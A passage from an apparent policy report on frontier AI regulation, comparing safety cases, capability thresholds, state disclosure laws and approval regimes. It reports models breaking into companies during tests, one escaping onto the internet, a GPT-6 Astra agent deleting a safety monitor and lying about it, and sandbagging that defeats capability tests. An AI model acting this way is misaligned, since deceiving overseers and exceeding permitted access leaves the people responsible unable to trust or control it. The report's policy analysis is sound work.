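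One engineer who had worked on a rail safety case agreed with Leveson that confirmation bias is a danger but thought it affected every kind of regulation (*NYTimes*). The rail case had also helped a team of 50 keep track of hazards over three years as people came and went. Wilkinson's answer to the concern about bias is that British and Australian inspectors exist to challenge companies' arguments, but this answers the objection only where the inspectors are good enough. Tracy White, who works with a safety regulator, told Leveson in the same discussion that a weakness of fixed rules is that a company can follow them without explaining why that was enough.

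Wilkinson concedes that there are few rigorous studies, and says that Leveson gives no source for her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. He relies on a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies first examined their operations systematically when they wrote a safety case. Opinions on the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Because the review covered perceived benefits, it is better evidence of what practitioners believed than of how many accidents they avoided.

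*Safety Cases*, a later paper from a British society for safety engineers, finds plenty of research on how to structure and review safety cases but very little on whether they make anything safer. Sujan et al. (2015), who considered safety cases for healthcare, also call for evidence on effectiveness and cost, and note that the method has sometimes encouraged box-ticking. The accident record therefore does not establish that either safety cases or fixed rules are better. The most defensible claim for safety cases is that writing them can make companies find hazards they had overlooked.

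### Which differences from AI matter

SUBSAFE is the strongest precedent for fixed rules, but it governs designs that change far more slowly than frontier models do. Its record therefore supports rules for the parts of a developer's operation that change little, such as who can copy model weights, more than it supports rules about how a model must behave. Offshore platforms are closer to AI in their variety, but their engineers knew how gas burns and steel corrodes before they wrote a safety case. AI developers have no comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does.

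Accident data are also scarcer for AI. Between 1996 and 2009, American regulators recorded 79 cases in the Gulf of Mexico in which a company lost control of a well. Investigators could study these for warning signs before Macondo. AI developers have disclosed only a handful of serious incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, and none resembles the mass-casualty events that safety cases for AI are supposed to rule out. If researchers could not isolate the effect of safety cases from decades of oil data, they will not do so from a few years of AI incidents. But a regulator can learn a great deal from a single well-investigated failure, as the Navy did from the loss of the submarine Thresher.

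Experienced inspectors may be the most important difference. The American offshore regulator struggled to hire engineers even after Deepwater Horizon. In 2015 it could offer new recruits about $40,000, roughly half the industry average. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with much richer companies. It would also lack a legal standard that the courts had already interpreted, which British inspectors had from the start.

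The North Sea experience has its limits, and it comes from a system in which trained officials outside the company could refuse a safety case. The Nimrod is a closer precedent for OpenAI, where the people who judge the case are inside the company, because the organisation that wanted to keep the aircraft flying had also commissioned the argument that it was safe.

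## Capability thresholds that trigger duties

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, and a developer whose model reaches it takes on further duties. It differs from a coverage threshold, which uses computing power or revenue to decide whom a law covers. Every offshore installation in British waters needs a safety case, however ordinary, but AI developers release models far more often than oil companies build platforms, and many releases are small updates. Capability thresholds pick out the models that need closer attention.

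The approach owes much to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing "responsible scaling policies", under which safeguards increase with a model's abilities. Anthropic uses that name for its own policy. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 text describes each step.

### From a dangerous ability to a duty

The developer first names a dangerous ability. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions: the ability could plausibly lead to harm, testers can measure it, and the harm would be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025 three abilities qualified: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks,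 and speeding up AI research.

OpenAI describes two levels for each ability. At High, a model significantly increases an existing risk, and at Critical, it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

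OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance, for each test, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on how to fix problems in the laboratory. If the scores leave doubt, the company's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders.

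The test also needs a margin for error, like the year of improvement that the developer allowed for in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on capability, but the main text of its framework sets no fixed margin. Its advisory group weighs the scores together with the quality of the tests and other evidence, so whether a model has reached the threshold is a matter of judgement.

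Finally, the developer applies the duty attached to the level. The April 2025 text has these:

| Ability | Duty at High | Duty at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Stronger security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | As above, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
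| AI self-improvement | Stronger security | The same halt |

The duties for self-improvement are light. According to Diario TI's report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, OpenAI now rates its GPT-6.2 Astra model High in that category. Under the April 2025 text, that rating requires only better security, even though OpenAI describes High as the point by which its safety research should have made significant progress.

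A legislature could attach other duties to a threshold, such as stronger safeguards, a pause or notice to the government. Stronger safeguards limit what users can do with the model but let development continue. A pause gives staff time to fix problems, but it costs the developer more and needs a clear condition for ending. Notice costs little and gives officials time to prepare. The June executive order uses its classified benchmark partly in this way. A law could require notice at a low capability level and a safety case at a higher one, and order a pause if the case fails.

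### When a safety case is due

OpenAI's framework already contains something close to a threshold for safety cases. Staff write a Capabilities Report on every covered model, with its test results. If the advisory group decides that a model has reached High capability, the company also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in its planned use, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk.

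To address the risk from malicious users, the developer might claim that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, testing whether users can break the refusals doesn't show whether the company vets its customers properly. To address the risk that the model does harm on its own initiative, the developer could claim that the model follows instructions reliably, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need. The Hugging Face breach showed that the claim about access can easily fail.

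A capability threshold lets scarce reviewers focus on the few models that could do great harm. But the system then depends on the test that places a model below the threshold. If that test misses a dangerous ability, the developer avoids both the stronger safeguards and the duty to explain why they are enough. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for a full safety case for any frontier model above the threshold, and a short one for every other frontier model, arguing only that the model is below it. Outsiders could then challenge the tests.

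OpenAI also allows staff to reuse an existing Safeguards Report for a new model if the report covers the relevant risks. This saves work when the new model is a minor update, but it is riskier when the model behaves differently, because monitors that worked on its predecessor may not work on it.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would reach Critical, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

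This was a sensible use of the margin. OpenAI acted without proof that the model was dangerous, and under the framework, staff are to start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The two-week training pause in August was in addition to these controls. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with ordinary ChatGPT subscribers due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

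The wording of OpenAI's April 2025 framework helps explain how the company's highest danger rating led to a release within two days. The framework requires development to halt only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company had not yet written that standard in April 2025, and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Its own staff can therefore end the halt by writing the standard. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but the advisory group and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

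The release was not necessarily reckless, because a public model that refuses hacking requests could be less dangerous than the unrestricted version inside the company, and the limits on access did change who could use Astra's abilities. The harder problem was development, which the Critical duties also cover. The chatbot incident of 20 September came less than three weeks after the Critical rating. The company had spent the summer tightening its controls but still overestimated them.

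### Anthropic's pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, both from that month. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work and on risk reports. It kept the idea of thresholds, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes extra safeguards that apply as models reach set levels of capability and risk.

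The argument for the change is that one company's pause does not stop the others, and may leave less careful developers with the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a broader version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks a leading company can do more to move its competitors towards better safety practices.

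The argument against the new condition is that it will seldom be met. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless Anthropic counts a few months as a significant lead, it will usually be free to continue. Developers are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the pledge would lapse when it was most useful. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. A threshold that triggered a pause would at least have set a test in advance.

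OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but it sets more conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone else.

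Anthropic still pauses training at times. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Diario TI, he presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders have no way to know when Anthropic would delay training again, or to make it do so.

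### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's essay and a statement from OpenAI a few hours later both try to remove the problem of competitors by applying thresholds to everyone. Amodei wants a law, covering only frontier developers, that would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability levels without a matching improvement in safety, rather than cap computing power. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency, such as the U.S. government's AI testing centre, would set the levels. Amodei proposes no values for them.

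Amodei also suggests a waiting period when a developer produces a much more capable model. For the first 60 to 90 days, the developer could use the model for safety research but not to help build its successors, and the agency could extend the wait. One reason for such a limit is the speed of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

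In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. This demonstration would be very like a safety case. Requiring it in advance is better than imposing a duty only after tests find that a model has crossed the threshold.

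OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other tests. A model reads text that it has not seen in training and assigns a probability to each next token. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. A lower L means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a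 probability of 37 percent, the model at 0.76 gave it 47 percent, and a model between 0.68 and 0.70 would give it about 50 percent.

A limit at 0.70, for example, would stop developers just short of that range. Pachocki would keep such a limit in place until researchers could understand and monitor models well enough, perhaps with a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. But he set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

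Perplexity could give earlier warning than tests of finished models, because developers can measure it during the first stage of training. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures. But it does not show which dangerous abilities a model has, and it has the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Microsoft's AI chief shares Pachocki's doubts about comparing scores between laboratories. Perplexity is therefore better suited to deciding when a developer must run fuller tests or write a safety case than to showing that a model is safe.

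The two proposals differ most on who would judge. The agency Amodei proposes could block a model, whereas Altman and Brockman rely on shared standards and give governments no specific role. But in a separate policy statement, OpenAI asks governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI has not explained how these two positions fit together.

Some critics think that thresholds are not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. If nobody can show that a system far beyond human ability is safe, a threshold enforced by a strict agency would work as a ban, while a lenient agency would approve systems on weak evidence. Others doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches Amodei's essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research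 group, says that the lobbying aims at minimal oversight, according to Diario TI.

### Where thresholds fail

Tests can miss a model's abilities because the testers don't know how to draw them out or because the model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to work around sandbagging where it can, and otherwise to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. But testers will have no reason to assume that bound if the model sandbags well enough to avoid suspicion.

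Real incidents can reveal abilities that tests miss. In the July breach, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability on Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A developer should have to count the use of such a vulnerability as evidence when it decides which cybersecurity level a model has reached, although one case does not show that the model can break into many critical systems.

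A developer that writes its own thresholds can also change them. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because the risk did not fit its new criteria for severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a list of research subjects that have no High or Critical levels. Some of these changes had good reasons. For example, OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and it gave self-improvement its own category. Thresholds have to change as researchers learn more, but the company that benefits from a looser threshold should not be the only one to approve it. An outside agency would help, although industry would lobby it.

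The most serious weakness is that a model can cause trouble well below any threshold. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. KTVU reports that it guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two. Meta's Muse model got onto the internet during a test because of a misconfiguration and hacked another company. Guessing a password doesn't require Critical capability, and none of these incidents came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They happened because of how the models behaved and how poorly their developers had contained them.

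Capability thresholds do not measure how a model tends to behave. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, not because it had crossed a new threshold. In October, OpenAI also disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets no separate threshold for a tendency to undermine safeguards. OpenAI must consider that tendency only once a model has reached High or Critical in a tracked category. Astra had reached one of those levels, but a less capable model with the same tendency would trigger no new duty. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly fill this gap by requiring companies to report any model that hides from a monitor, whatever its other abilities.

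## Mandatory public disclosure

A disclosure law lets a developer write its own thresholds and safeguards but requires it to publish them. The state can then penalise the developer for misdescribing its safety measures or for failing to follow them. California has had such a law since the start of 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed close copies.

Mandatory disclosure, like safety cases, responds to the fact that developers know more about their models than officials do. If companies must publish their safety policies, officials can check whether they follow them, even without knowing which safeguards will work. For example, if a policy requires two people to approve any copying of model weights and one employee copies them alone, officials can prove the breach from access logs without arguing about how dangerous the model is. Publication also lets researchers, customers and competitors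 compare policies and notice when a company weakens one. The experts who advised California drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

The drawback is that nobody has to decide whether the policy is any good. A company can comply perfectly with a weak one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried a much stricter bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, according to Bustamante's account for the European Audiovisual Observatory. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Besides meeting the shutdown requirement, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor and assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill. They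 could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A court might therefore have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, which is close to the question a safety case answers. Fines would have run up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for repeat offences, so even the cheapest covered model could have brought a first fine of about $10 million.

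Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a model's size and cost were poor guides to its danger, because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He said a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

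Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The group also thought access to developers' safety cases would help outsiders understand how companies justify their decisions. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took up transparency and incident reporting but does not mention safety cases.

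Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that it put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. By then, amendments had removed the independent audits that were due to start in 2030 and would have provided much of that verification. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and made risk assessments of models in internal use confidential. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025 and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) called the law's contents "commonsense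 guardrails".

The new law did not resolve Newsom's objection about size, because it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that small firms can build powerful models, and the working group had given the same warning. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

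### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk, the term on which most of the statute's duties depend. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

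A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore drop a pause pledge, as Anthropic did in February, as long as it explained why.

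A developer must publish a short model report, called a transparency report, when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to third parties. Models used only inside the company don't need one. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside involvement.

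For internal models, large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and the public cannot obtain them. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

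Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The rules do not protect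 outside red-teamers, who are contractors, although they may find problems that staff have missed.

The penalties are modest. Under the full text of *SB 53* (2025), as posted by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. For the smallest company in that category, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. A false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The fines do not apply to smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents.

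Industry groups still thought the fines were too high for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also feared that hackers or foreign governments would target the quarterly summaries. The security concern is reasonable, since a state emergency office would hold descriptions of what the most capable unreleased models can do.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed them in March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends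 the RAISE Act*, another firm's summary, describes the amended act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

The differences are in reporting and administration. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules under it, and the state's Attorney General will also enforce some duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The rulemaking power may be the larger change, because if companies publish thin summaries, New York officials may be able to demand more detail by regulation, while California's would need a new statute.

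Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day but doesn't require large developers to publish a framework until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines that rise to $3 million after a first violation. Developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which would make companies easier to compare. From 2028 an independent auditor must also check compliance every year.

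From January 2027, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it files an annual disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. This is registration rather than licensing, because the act does not let officials refuse a developer on safety grounds. The fee is sensible because it funds administration without depending on the state budget.

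### OpenAI's framework and a safety case

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. The EU code also involves reports to a regulator. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The table compares the framework with the parts of a safety case.

| Part of a safety case | OpenAI's framework | What a reviewer would still need |
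|---|---|---|
| Objective | Uses the legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and promises to keep risk at "acceptable levels" | How likely such an event may be before the risk is unacceptable |
| Arguments | Describes how staff assess a model | The reasoning that leads from one model's results to acceptable risk |
| Evidence | Lists the kinds of tests and expert reviews | The results, which appear in separate reports, and the scores that count as warnings |
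| Scope | Covers released models, and internal ones "in some cases" | The conditions under which a particular model is safe |
| Review and decision | An internal advisory group makes recommendations; outside experts "may" contribute | An independent person who can reject the case |

Some of these gaps are unavoidable because a framework covers every model. Each model's transparency report fills part of the gap with test results, but neither document has to contain the connecting argument. The Assembly committee acknowledged that SB 53 sets no particular standard for disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk.

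For each model it approves, OpenAI commits to documenting its justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. The document could be a real safety case or a single paragraph. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish it or show it to an official, but a small amendment could. Readers could then challenge the reasoning, though they still could not stop the release.

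The framework is also hard to enforce on its most important point, whether a model is safe enough to release. An Attorney General could check whether OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, reviews the framework every 12 months and publishes changes within 30 days. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI released a model whose remaining risk was above "acceptable levels", because the company bases that decision on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The state would probably have to show that staff skipped the process. Fines for breaking their own commitments also give companies a reason to keep those commitments vague.

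The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same wording as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, but it does not carry the duty to halt development. Because OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, the state probably cannot enforce the commitment to halt. A false claim that the company had followed that commitment could still be a violation. Other developers may have put more of their commitments into their legal frameworks.

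The Frontier Governance Framework goes further in one respect by adding tiers for loss of control, which cover a model's ability to deceive people and avoid monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

### The summer's incidents and the reporting rule

Most of the 2026 incidents probably fall outside the reporting duty. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require harm. Two require death or bodily injury, one after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Google's and Meta's models hacked were too small to meet any of these three definitions.

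The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such behaviour is exempt if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exemption might not apply to the July breach, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, not for deception of its own staff. But getting through a security flaw is not obviously deception, and lawyers could dispute whether the breach increased the risk of a catastrophe or only revealed it. The GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor from some code and then lied about it fits the wording better, though OpenAI could argue that deleting one monitor did not materially increase any catastrophic risk.

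The developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported. Under OpenAI's framework, safety incidents go through a broad internal system before staff decide whether the law requires a report. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but officials do not have to review these reports.

Legislators chose this narrow definition in the September 2025 amendments, which limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. The limit spares companies from reporting every odd test result, but it also excludes near misses, which can warn regulators before harm occurs. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will not help much with this. Illinois uses California's four categories, so an event that California does not count will not trigger the 72-hour deadline either.

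Outsiders also have little official evidence of how well developers complied in the law's first year. Incident reports, whistleblower reports to the state and the summaries on internal models are all exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Since few companies train models this large, officials may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the report anonymous.

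## Filing a report, needing approval, and the power to halt a model

Under SB 53, large developers send California summaries of the risks from their unreleased models, but the law gives officials no power to halt a model. A report matters more when its reader can act on it. Legislators can connect a report to a decision in four main ways, listed here from loosest to strictest.

| Arrangement | What the developer does | What the regulator's silence means |
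|---|---|---|
| File and proceed | Sends a report and carries on | Nothing, because the regulator has no decision to make |
| Proceed unless halted | Carries on until an order to stop arrives | The model stays in use |
| File and wait | Sends a report and waits a fixed time, such as 60 days | Consent, once the time runs out |
| Approval | Applies and waits for a yes | Refusal, for as long as the silence lasts |

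American drug law shows why it matters whether a regulator's silence counts as approval. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was incomplete and repeatedly asked for more, which kept the 60 days from running out. Doctors in Europe then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. If Kelsey had been too busy to reply, the company could have started selling it. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

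Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successors. This follows the older approach, because the wait would end automatically unless the agency extended it.

### Wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking

A regulator can allow a dangerous model or block a safe one. An invented example shows how the four arrangements trade off these mistakes.

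Suppose developers finish 100 frontier models in a year, and one of them would cause $20 billion in damage if released. Delaying a safe model costs $100 million a month in lost benefits. A review takes a month. Reviewers recognise the dangerous model 80 percent of the time, and they wrongly hold one safe model in 20 for another six months. Officials who can only halt models are just as accurate, but they act after half the damage has happened.

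| Arrangement | Expected damage ($ billion) | Delay and wrongful blocking ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and proceed | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Proceed unless halted | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| File and wait a month | 4 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Approval for all 100 models | 4 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Approval for the ten most capable | 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

Delaying 99 safe models for a month costs $9.9 billion, and holding about five of them for six more months costs another $3 billion. Approval therefore looks worse than a halt power if every model needs it, but much better if only the ten models above a capability threshold need it and the dangerous model is one of them. If the dangerous model falls below the threshold, the last row is wrong and the full $20 billion of damage occurs.

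The ranking also depends on how bad the damage is. If the dangerous model would cause $200 billion in damage, requiring approval for all 100 models costs about $53 billion in total, and a halt power costs about $123 billion. A halt power is weakest against harm that is fast and irreversible.

Waiting and approval cost the same in the table only because the reviewers finish on time. If they reach only half the models, a waiting rule lets the other half go ahead unreviewed after a month, and the total cost rises to $23.4 billion, which is worse than having no review. An approval rule keeps the unreviewed models off the market, and if clearing the backlog takes six more months, the total is about $47 billion. Understaffing therefore leads mainly to dangerous releases under a waiting rule and to blocked useful products under an approval rule.

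Regulators also worry more about approving a dangerous product than about blocking a useful one, because people harmed by a product can be identified, while those who would have benefited from a blocked one usually never find out. This can make an approving agency too cautious, though pressure from a rich industry pushes the other way.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU both requires companies to file reports and has the power to halt a model. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on "providers", the companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that disagreements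 over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft. The Act states these duties in a few lines. Independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

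The code's chapter on safety and security requires two main documents. One is a safety framework covering all the provider's models with systemic risk, much like those under SB 53. It must address four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, the provider defines levels of risk, explains how it will decide whether a level is acceptable, and builds in a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced it.

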